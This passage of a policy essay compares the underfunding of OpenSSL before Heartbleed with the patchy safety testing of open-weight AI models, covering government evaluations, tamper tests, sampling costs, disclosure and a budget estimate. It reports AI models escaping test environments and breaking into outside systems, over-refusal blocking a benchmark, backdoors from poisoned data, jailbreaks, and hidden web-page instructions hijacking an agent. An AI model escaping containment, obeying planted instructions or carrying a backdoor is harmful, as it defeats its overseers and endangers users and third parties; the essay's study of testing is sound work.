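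OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The team then compared the altered copies with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous abilities.

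OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. It released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Outside reviewers saw an early draft of the testing method and some preliminary results. One of them, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked only at whether the method could show how dangerous a fine-tuned gpt-oss would be. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

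Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run some privately. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results but none for hacking ability, for resistance to hijacking or for how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists these gaps. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.)

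Unlike OpenSSL before Heartbleed, Z.ai is a rich company. It had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, so lack of money doesn't explain the omission. A likelier explanation is that a test showing that the model helps hackers might draw the attention of regulators, whereas a good coding score attracts customers.

Z.ai was more careful two months later. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards first, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a test that might change the decision to release them has to come before the release.

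Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

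Filtering may work better in other fields. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safety methods applied later in training did. But attack and defence in cybersecurity use much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list filtering such subjects as an unsolved problem. Moonshot's two scores also don't show how quickly someone could train the missing skills back in.

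### Governments

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about eight times as much. Both also test closed models, so only part of each budget goes to open ones.

CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The table below covers later tests, up to July 2026. Its details come from CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking and its report on GLM-5.2, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

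| Model | Tester | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | CAISI | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | About eight months behind leading US models overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | July 2026 | About five months behind on short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | July 2026 | Similar overall to a US model from December 2025 |
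| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | AISI | July 2026 | Four to seven months behind at hacking |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Both | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |

Every model in the table comes from one of three Chinese companies. This is partly because of the mandate of CAISI, which is part of NIST, a standards agency. The mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and how widely people adopt foreign ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

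These are sensible ways to choose if the aim is to follow a rival or to warn defenders. They also led both institutes to the same three models in 2026, while most of the 37 families in RAND's review appear to have had no published government test. A model that millions of people use but doesn't lead in anything probably wouldn't qualify.

According to its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up was sound. It then ran nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in hacking, software, science and mathematics. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

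CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve producing a working attack with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

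The testers tried public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) but did not fine-tune the model or edit its weights to remove the refusals. CAISI acknowledges that people can do both, and treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The most detailed government report on an open-weight model therefore leaves out the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

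AISI tested only hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, at an estimated $46 a run. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Refusals caused little difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a few tasks, and the testers asked again.

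The two institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, which was unusual because the weights were not yet out. Moonshot planned to release them by 27 July. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it a way in. They could run only a few evaluations before the release because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

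Neither institute appears to have published a second full test of a model it had already covered. Older models reappear only as comparisons for newer ones. These comparisons are still useful, partly because they show how much scores can vary. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the Kimi K3 report, but 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month. A difference of two or three points between two models therefore probably means little.

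AISI has said that it will keep evaluating the leading open-weight models. It is less certain that its American counterpart will. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It apparently did publish during part of the autumn. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes one on GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, after members of Congress had begun to ask about the lack of published research. The list has nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

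### The American review that left out open weights

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that could have made the US government a regular tester of open-weight models before their release. It called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before the public gets them. A classified benchmark, based largely on hacking ability, determines which models the scheme covers, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*

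On 4 August officials previewed the scheme to AI companies at the White House. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exempt open-weight models, which two people with knowledge of the meeting confirmed. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cited people familiar with the meeting who said the administration was considering adding open-weight models later.

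The officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). As of 10 September, the government still had not published the rules (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the exemption still applies.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign to stop the government from restricting Chinese open models. The campaign was led by the chip company Nvidia, which is also a leading American developer of open-weight models, and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign won more than it should have.

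MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During security testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. Under the exemption, publishing them would spare that version a review that its closed predecessor would have faced.

MacCarthy disputes the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy argues that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by using their answers to train another model, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. I find this only half convincing, because the developer of a closed model can at least cut off a customer who strips its safeguards.

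The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* raises a more practical objection. The developer of a closed model controls one particular model, its safeguards and when customers get access, so officials have something definite to examine. Other people start changing an open-weight model as soon as it is public.

That is true after the release, but until then the developer of an open-weight model also has one definite model and complete control over it. Officials could test that model before release, along with copies they had fine-tuned for harm. Because the developer can't take the weights back, testing in those last 30 days matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

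MacCarthy also wants the government to outlaw models that fail testing, and to enforce the ban through the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. The government could pay for testing without taking this much bigger step.

### Academics, nonprofits and philanthropy

Academics do a lot of work on open-weight models. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. In 258 cases, the research required access to the weights. Nearly 90% of these papers had authors at academic institutions, and about half had authors at companies.

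The study sorts researchers' uses of models into eight kinds. Five of them, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, require the weights. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings mostly require them too. The eighth, prompting, works equally well on closed models. Researchers did almost nothing else in the 137 papers on closed models that CSET used for comparison.

A thorough evaluation of an open-weight model requires fine-tuning it and examining its internals, and academics have the skills and access to do both. But a paper that fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions counts the same in the study as one that fine-tunes it to see whether it becomes dangerous, so the 258 cases are not all safety tests. The models were also fairly old and small. GPT-2, from 2019, accounts for 49 of the cases, and most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters,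 small enough for a university to run on one or a few graphics chips.

Funding may influence which models academics choose. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to classify each paper's funders from its acknowledgements, then compared papers from the same year and field. Papers with public funding were more likely to use open-weight models, while those whose authors had received cloud or model credits from a company were less likely to.

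These are only associations. The credits may not have changed which models researchers chose, because those who already planned to study a closed model had good reason to apply for them. But such an effect would not be surprising, since credit for OpenAI's service can't pay for an experiment on DeepSeek's weights. Grants of hardware or supercomputer time were associated with more open-weight use.

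Neither study can show how much philanthropies spend on testing open-weight models. Miller and colleagues looked at who wrote the papers rather than who paid for them. Trišović and Sivaloganathan put philanthropic foundations in the same "private" category as companies, and they don't separate tests of a model from other uses of it. Philanthropies may well fund testing that neither study captures. A typical research grant would pay for a project that ends in a paper, and the researchers would have no obligation to repeat their tests on the next release.

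Nonprofits come closer to regular testing but are still not very close. SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, and the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2's result is closer to CAISI's result on the ten ExploitBench tasks than to its result on the 30 openly malicious requests, presumably because SaferAI's tasks also had no stated criminal purpose.

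METR measures the length of tasks a model can handle, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, METR's latest result for a Chinese model as of spring 2026 was still the one for Kimi K2 from November 2025. Kimi K2 had completed about half of the tasks that take a person 58 minutes. Several stronger Chinese models had come out since.

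Companies also sell scans that search model files for malicious code, but these do not test how a model behaves.

### Checks that nobody visibly pays for

People who pay for work on open-weight models mostly pay for the particular results they need, as they did with OpenSSL before Heartbleed. OpenAI wanted to know whether it could safely publish gpt-oss, CAISI wants to know how far behind China is, AISI wants to give defenders some warning, and academics need results they can publish.

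The best-documented gap is the lack of tests of the worst a model could do after tampering. Casper and colleagues looked for such tests and found hardly any, as did RAND in its review. Developers could have run them without reporting them, but it would be odd for so many not to report good results.

Derivative models get even less attention. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The purpose of those models is at least openly stated. A closer parallel to Heartbleed is a firm that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers' questions, and accidentally weakens its refusals. Researchers have shown that this happens. None of the government reports covers a derivative, and the original developer has no particular reason to test other people's changes to its model.

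Widely used models that aren't at the frontier also have no obvious funder for testing. The larger version of gpt-oss had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI tested it before release, but only against the attacks of 2025. Somebody would have to repeat the tests periodically to learn whether the model withstands newer methods of tampering, even though it no longer gets much attention. Few are willing to take on this routine work for models, just as few were for OpenSSL in 2012.

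The amount of private testing is harder to estimate. AISI tested open-weight models throughout 2025 and published nothing about it until July 2026, and CAISI may also have unpublished results. Banks and other large users presumably run their own checks before they rely on a model. But a bank that finds a problem can switch to a different model and has little reason to tell its competitors, so the next user has to pay for the same test or go without testing.

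## Where the comparison between code and model weights holds and where it fails

Many organisations rely on the same few open-weight models, much as they rely on OpenSSL. OpenSSL went unchecked before Heartbleed because its users left the work to others and routine work went unrewarded, and open-weight models have both problems.

Some defenders of open models take the comparison further. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that publishing a model should bring in far more people to check it than one developer could employ, as publishing code does for software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that AI now needs the practices that made open-source software safer, such as shared tools and coordinated handling of flaws. The foundation isn't neutral, since it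 hosts OpenSSF and had just joined an alliance with NVIDIA to promote open models, but its paper concedes that published weights leave the developer's control.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) rejects the comparison, even for models whose developers publish all the training data and code along with the weights. It accepts that the comparison may hold for the ordinary code around a model.

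### The software that runs open models

A computer needs a program to turn a model's weights into answers. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to let people run Meta's LLaMA model without an expensive graphics chip. By 2026 it supported 104 families of models, and popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio depended on it.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 changes that llama.cpp accepted in its first three years. The companies that publish models did very little of the upkeep. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median number of changes from the model's own developer was zero. Model developers together made 6.7% of the changes, while llama.cpp's core team made 34% and people with no known employer made 30%.

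Chip companies were more active, because a chip that runs open models well is easier to sell. By 2026 NVIDIA was making about half of the changes to a component meant for every make of graphics chip, and at least one of its additions works only on NVIDIA chips. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's customers similarly paid for features they needed but not for general maintenance.

In June 2023 Gerganov founded the company ggml.ai with backing from investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Their money supported the project for a while but didn't provide a permanent income. In February 2026 the core team became employees of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open models. The code remains free, and the maintainers have salaries, unlike most of OpenSSL's in 2014. But their work now depends on one company's plans. Lee and colleagues want public money for this kind of maintenance,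 and want developers of large models to supply tested code for running them.

This software also has familiar kinds of flaws. In May 2026, researchers disclosed one in Ollama that could let strangers read a server's memory. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) put the number of affected servers at about 300,000. As with Heartbleed, the program trusted a stated size larger than the data it had received. Ollama fixed the flaw with an ordinary update.

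*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 public security notices about software built around language models and found no coding weakness unique to AI. Fixes can also fail, as they do in other software. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists a flaw in llama.cpp that bypassed the fix for an earlier one.

A funder could therefore pay for developers' time, audits, fuzzing and help with triage for llama.cpp, as the CII and its successors did for OpenSSL, but the weights are a harder case.

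### Reading code and sampling weights

Anyone who read OpenSSL's heartbeat code carefully could see that it never checked a message's stated length against its actual length, and so would mishandle every message with a false length. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights in this way. Testers have to run the model and look at its answers, so they learn only about the prompts they try.

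Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, and testers try *n* prompts chosen at random from the kind that users send. The chance that they never see the fault is:

```
P(miss) = (1 − 1/10,000)^n
```

With 1,000 prompts this comes to 0.905, so a test that sounds fairly thorough would miss the fault about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the testers need to bring the chance of a miss down to 5%:

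```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000
```

As a rule of thumb, the number of prompts needed to find a fault is three divided by the fault's frequency, so a fault that appears once in a million prompts takes about three million to find. Even a fault this rare can matter, because a model that receives a million prompts a day will give the dangerous answer about once a day.

The answers to 30,000 prompts are easy to generate, but at one minute each, a person would need 500 hours to judge them. A second model could do the grading, but if it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms alongside the three real faults that the testers could expect, and somebody would have to separate the two. The auditors who fuzzed OpenSSL could run millions of tests because a computer can detect a crash by itself.

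Testing a model on random prompts is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor, which may make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Zingg and colleagues report that a few poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant one. Publishing the data doesn't solve this, because there is far too much to inspect closely.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the published data produced the published weights. With software, they can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare it bit by bit with the published version. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and it gives different weights even with the same data and code. Researchers have developed ways to verify training, but so far these work only on small models.

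This contrast is weaker in practice because people may not read the code available to them, or may not understand it when they do. Zingg and colleagues compare what users could do, not what they are likely to do. Hardly anyone read the heartbeat code before its release, and three audits of OpenSSL missed a serious flaw that was about ten years old.

Testers can concentrate on subjects where a bad answer would do serious harm, rather than choosing prompts at random. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internals and fine-tune copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think the "many eyes" argument does apply to this sort of testing, though outsiders who lack the training data often can't tell why a fault arose.

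For routine scrutiny, testing a model has an advantage over reading code. Code reviewers have to study each new change, whereas testers can run the same prompts on every release and pay only for computing and grading. They need to rerun the whole set each time because training can change all of a model's weights at once, which makes earlier results weak evidence about the new version.

### Repair after release

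Operators had fixed all but five of the 100 most visited websites within 24 hours of OpenSSL's patch for Heartbleed, and the rest within 48 hours, according to Durumeric and colleagues.

The developer of a closed model can act just as fast. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but it could not recall or update the copies people already had.

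A developer can publish improved weights but may struggle to produce them. Zingg and colleagues report that quick methods, such as a little extra training, often fail to remove a fault and sometimes only hide it better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but costs too much to do after every discovery. Users who have modified the model may also have to redo their changes to adopt the new weights.

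Outsiders can do less about a fault in a model than about one in a program. AISLE sent OpenSSL suggested fixes with its reports, and Google forked OpenSSL when it wanted a different library. Nobel and colleagues point out that people who have only a model's weights cannot propose a reliable fix or take the model in a truly new direction. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that a user who relies on someone else's weights may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing better versions.

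Still, organizations outside the most popular sites repaired Heartbleed much more slowly. A year later, the security firm Venafi scanned 1,642 of the world's largest companies that had had vulnerable systems and found that 1,223 of them, or 74%, had not finished every step of the repair (Fortune, 2015). *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017) reported that an internet-wide search found about 238,000 vulnerable services in November 2015 and still found nearly 200,000 in January 2017.

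Installing the patch wasn't enough, since an attacker might already have stolen a site's private key. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

Even a good patch works only if people install it. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the notices in two waves to compare the groups, and found that a notice increased patching by 47%. The notices cost little and had a large effect, and something similar might work for models.

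Several groups can act on findings about released weights. A website that hosts models can remove one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to determined attackers. A company can choose another model or put its own filters around the one it has. The developer can correct the fault in the next release, and NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 US government report on open weights, adds that other developers can learn from it.

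None of this protects people from a copy an attacker already has, which is why tests before release matter so much. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, so a small group can use it while the developer looks for unexpected problems.

Testing early doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will last. According to Casper and colleagues, when outsiders attacked the best defences against harmful retraining, those defences survived only several hundred training steps, which is not much work for an attacker. A pre-release test may therefore show that no available safeguard is good enough, and the developer would then have to decide whether to publish the model at all.

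### Who is short of money

OpenSSL's maintainers knew the code and were willing to look after it, but had too little money to do so. Many developers of open-weight models have plenty of money. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded model family from each of ten organisations that released popular models in 2025, including Alibaba, Google, IBM, LG, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

Six of the ten mentioned filtering or choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. None mentioned releasing a model in stages, training it to resist tampering or tracing where its copies went. Some may have done this work without writing about it, but companies of this size are unlikely to have skipped it for lack of money. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models.

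A grant to Google or Alibaba for testing would probably replace money the company could have spent anyway. It also wouldn't make the results independent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that outsiders cannot verify whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Meta, for example, published a new series of open-weight models without any public assessment against its framework.

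The shortage is therefore mostly among outside testers, who need computers, staff and people who can judge the answers. They also face problems that aren't financial. Casper and colleagues report that several major developers don't consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Some developers are poorer. The nonprofits EleutherAI and Ai2 have published models with their data and training code, and individuals or small groups make many derivative models. A grant to one of these developers could pay for testing that would not otherwise happen, as the CII's grants did for OpenSSL. But these developers don't make most of the models that people are worried about.

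### Who is harmed

Heartbleed exposed the secrets of the organisations that ran OpenSSL and of their customers, so each organisation had a selfish reason to patch its servers. Every patched server also left attackers with one fewer target.

Misuse of a model is different because the victim may never have used the model. A criminal who uses an open-weight model to break into a company has no reason to install a safer version, and Zingg and colleagues point out that honest users who do install it protect nobody, because the attack was never aimed at them.

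This changes the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, each of the 50 firms benefited from a check of the shared library, so a group of them could have split the bill and each gained more than it paid. Suppose instead that a test for misuse costs 100 and prevents 500 in harm to the public but none to the firms. Splitting the bill would cost each firm 2 and bring it no benefit, so the firms would have no reason to pay even if they could coordinate perfectly.

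Heartbleed also harmed people who had never chosen OpenSSL, such as the patients of Community Health Systems whose data was stolen in an attack that began with the bug. But the hospital company was a victim too, so it had its own reasons to prevent the breach. Companies that use open models may also have some reason to pay for testing if they fear that misuse will lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a ban on a model they depend on. That reason is probably weaker than direct losses would be.

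Many faults in models hurt the people who use them. A model may be unreliable, or may leak a company's data because somebody planted a backdoor. It may also obey instructions that a stranger has hidden on a web page. Zingg and colleagues describe a shop that hides text on a product page to make a customer's AI agent buy a more expensive item.

| Problem | Who mainly suffers | Do users have a reason to pay for tests? |
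|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | Users and their customers | Yes |
| Hidden backdoor | Users and their customers | Yes, though testers may not find it |
| Hidden instructions on a web page | Users | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse | Other people | Very little |

NTIA draws a similar distinction and considers faults the user doesn't want easier to prevent than harm the user intends. The unwanted faults also fit the OpenSSL comparison much better, since users would gain from shared tests and might pay for them if someone organised it.

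One evaluation can cover both kinds of problem, but a funder shouldn't assume that it will. A group of banks would want to know whether a model makes mistakes with loan applications. It would be much less interested in whether the model helps people attack hospitals.

### How long a test result stays useful

OpenSSL issued updates to version 1.0.1 for 1,653 days, or about four and a half years. An audit of that version could have stayed useful for much of that time because each update changed only part of the code.

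Models go out of date much faster than code. CAISI published its evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and Z.ai announced the next version on 14 August, so the report covered the company's newest model for about six weeks at most. The German fund can take about six months to agree a contract, so two or three newer models might appear before a contract to test a particular model begins.

New kinds of model also arrive in large numbers. Lee and colleagues counted nine new Chinese models in llama.cpp in the last quarter of 2025 and seven more in the first quarter of 2026. A tester examining each of these thoroughly would have had less than two weeks per model, even ignoring models from other countries.

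People keep using old models after new ones arrive, though. Casper and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.x, a series of image models from 2022, among the models people commonly use to make deepfakes. A company that has built a product around a model may also keep that model for years, because replacing it means retesting the whole product. Since nobody can withdraw the weights, a model can stay in use long after its developer has lost interest in it.

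Testers therefore need to examine new releases quickly and return to old ones that people still use. Paying for a single report is a poor way to support either job. A set of tests and a team that knows how to run them stay useful for longer, although the team has to replace questions as the answers end up in models' training data and attackers find new methods.

### Publishing what testers find

When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually tell the maintainers privately and publish it after the maintainers have written a patch. Google told OpenSSL about Heartbleed six days before OpenSSL disclosed it. Attacks soon followed, but by then everyone who ran a server could get the patch.

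When a tester finds a way to misuse released weights, there may be no fix to wait for before publishing. Publishing the details could help attackers for as long as copies of the model exist, but the alternative may be to keep them private indefinitely. The damage may also extend to other models, because attacks that researchers develop on one model's weights sometimes work on others, according to Zingg and colleagues.

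Software researchers sometimes face this problem too. In 2026 the security firm Striga published two flaws in Ollama's update system for Windows after 90 days without a fix. Users could at least protect themselves once they knew, by turning off automatic updates. The likely victims of a misused model usually have no similar way to protect themselves.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Buyers can't avoid a weakness they haven't heard of, other researchers can't check the result, and the developer is under less pressure to do better next time. Secrecy hurts defenders too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices that began with open ones.

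A reasonable compromise is to publish the area in which a model failed and how badly, and to give the details only to those who can use them for defence, such as the developer, the sites that host the model and government institutes. Most buyers need only the published result. This would keep some useful knowledge from the public, but the same would be true of a software flaw that nobody could patch.

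### What the differences change for a funder

Released weights can't be repaired or recalled, and this difference from code does the most to change what a funder buys. Much of the money after Heartbleed paid people to repair code, and Alpha-Omega's engineers still spend part of their time on repairs. An outside funder can rarely pay for a repair to a model, so it should put more of its money into tests before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also finds that precautions matter most at that stage. Tests before release require the developer's cooperation, so access to the model is as important as the budget.

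Who is harmed matters nearly as much, because it determines which tests need outside money. Users have good reasons to pay for reliability tests, and a funder may only need to bring them together, but they have little reason to pay for misuse tests. A government or charity with a limited budget should therefore generally start with misuse tests.

Who is short of money affects who should receive grants more than what work the grants should fund. Most grants should go to independent testers instead of the companies that make the models. The main exceptions are small nonprofit developers and the maintainers of software such as llama.cpp.

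A one-off audit is worth less for a model than for code, because models are short-lived and their behaviour has to be sampled. This strengthens the case for a permanent team with reusable tests, enough computing power to run tens of thousands of prompts and enough people to check the answers. OpenSSL would have benefited from a permanent team too, so the difference is one of degree.

Disclosure has the least effect on what the funder pays for. Storing dangerous results securely adds some cost, and the funder, the testers and the developer have to agree before testing starts on who will see which findings.

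## Which funding models could pay for routine testing of open-weight models

Routine testing of every widely used open-weight model would probably cost several million euros a year. The estimate below is only illustrative, because it combines a few published prices with assumptions about the rest.

### What the testing might cost

Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from a sixteen-month period, or about 28 a year. Testing 28 families a year would cost €1.4 million at €50,000 per family, or €7 million at €250,000.

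*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-documented price for the computing needed to test AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Running nine models on nine benchmarks in the shared testing system built for the paper cost about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a slightly larger set of results from the same system, the average run cost $190, but the most expensive cost $2,829.

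One run per benchmark isn't enough, because agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running all nine benchmarks eight times would raise the cost of testing nine models to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

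Open models can be much cheaper to run than closed ones. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that, at April 2025 prices, one set of difficult research questions cost $1,265 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but $9 on DeepSeek-R1 and $15 on a Llama model. The largest open models have since grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a tester who wants to fine-tune a copy needs enough hardware to hold it.

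Specialists' work probably costs more than the computing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a basic audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Those auditors would examine the company's private records as well as its models, so testing downloaded weights should cost less.

Testers also have to contain the models they test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

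The table treats a dollar as a euro, which is accurate enough for an estimate this rough.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| New families | 28 at €150,000 | €4.2 million |
| Repeat tests of older families still in wide use | 20 at €50,000 | €1.0 million |
| Popular derivative models | 100 at €5,000 | €0.5 million |
| Upkeep of the tests, security and management | 10 people at €100,000 | €1.0 million |
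| Total | | €6.7 million |

The €150,000 for a new family consists of €35,000 for computing, €50,000 for three people working two months each, and €65,000, which is mostly a guess, for fine-tuning copies of the model to be harmful and hiring outside experts in biology and hacking. A derivative gets one automated run through the benchmarks, at roughly the price Kapoor and colleagues paid. If each new family needed as much work as the cheapest company audit, the amount in the first row would double.

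The programme would need about 24 staff, not counting the outside experts. Hiring them may be harder than raising the money, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the most advanced AI for safety. The total cost is about two-thirds of CAISI's budget, or of what the German fund spends on software in an average year. A government or a group of large companies could afford that, but not a university department.

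### What open weights make easier

Anyone proposing a funding model has to say who would pay and why, what exactly they would buy, whether the tester would be independent, whether the money would last, and whether the testing would cover models from other countries, above all China.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, whether the developer is American or Chinese. This helps testers stay independent. Testers of closed models depend on the developer for access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts pressure on them to avoid findings that might keep them from being invited back.

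This advantage begins only when the weights come out, which is too late for testing before release. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before deployment. But some developers offer a model as an online service before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), and CAISI and AISI tested it before the weights came out. A funder can pay a team to be ready to test models in the period between the two releases, although the team can't fine-tune a model through a service that doesn't allow it.

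### A pooled corporate fund

The companies most likely to join a fund like the CII are those that profit when open models spread. In August 2026, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and others signed an open letter supporting open weights. AI News pointed out that NVIDIA, IBM and Dell have commercial reasons to want many models in use, because running a model takes chips and computers no matter who made it.

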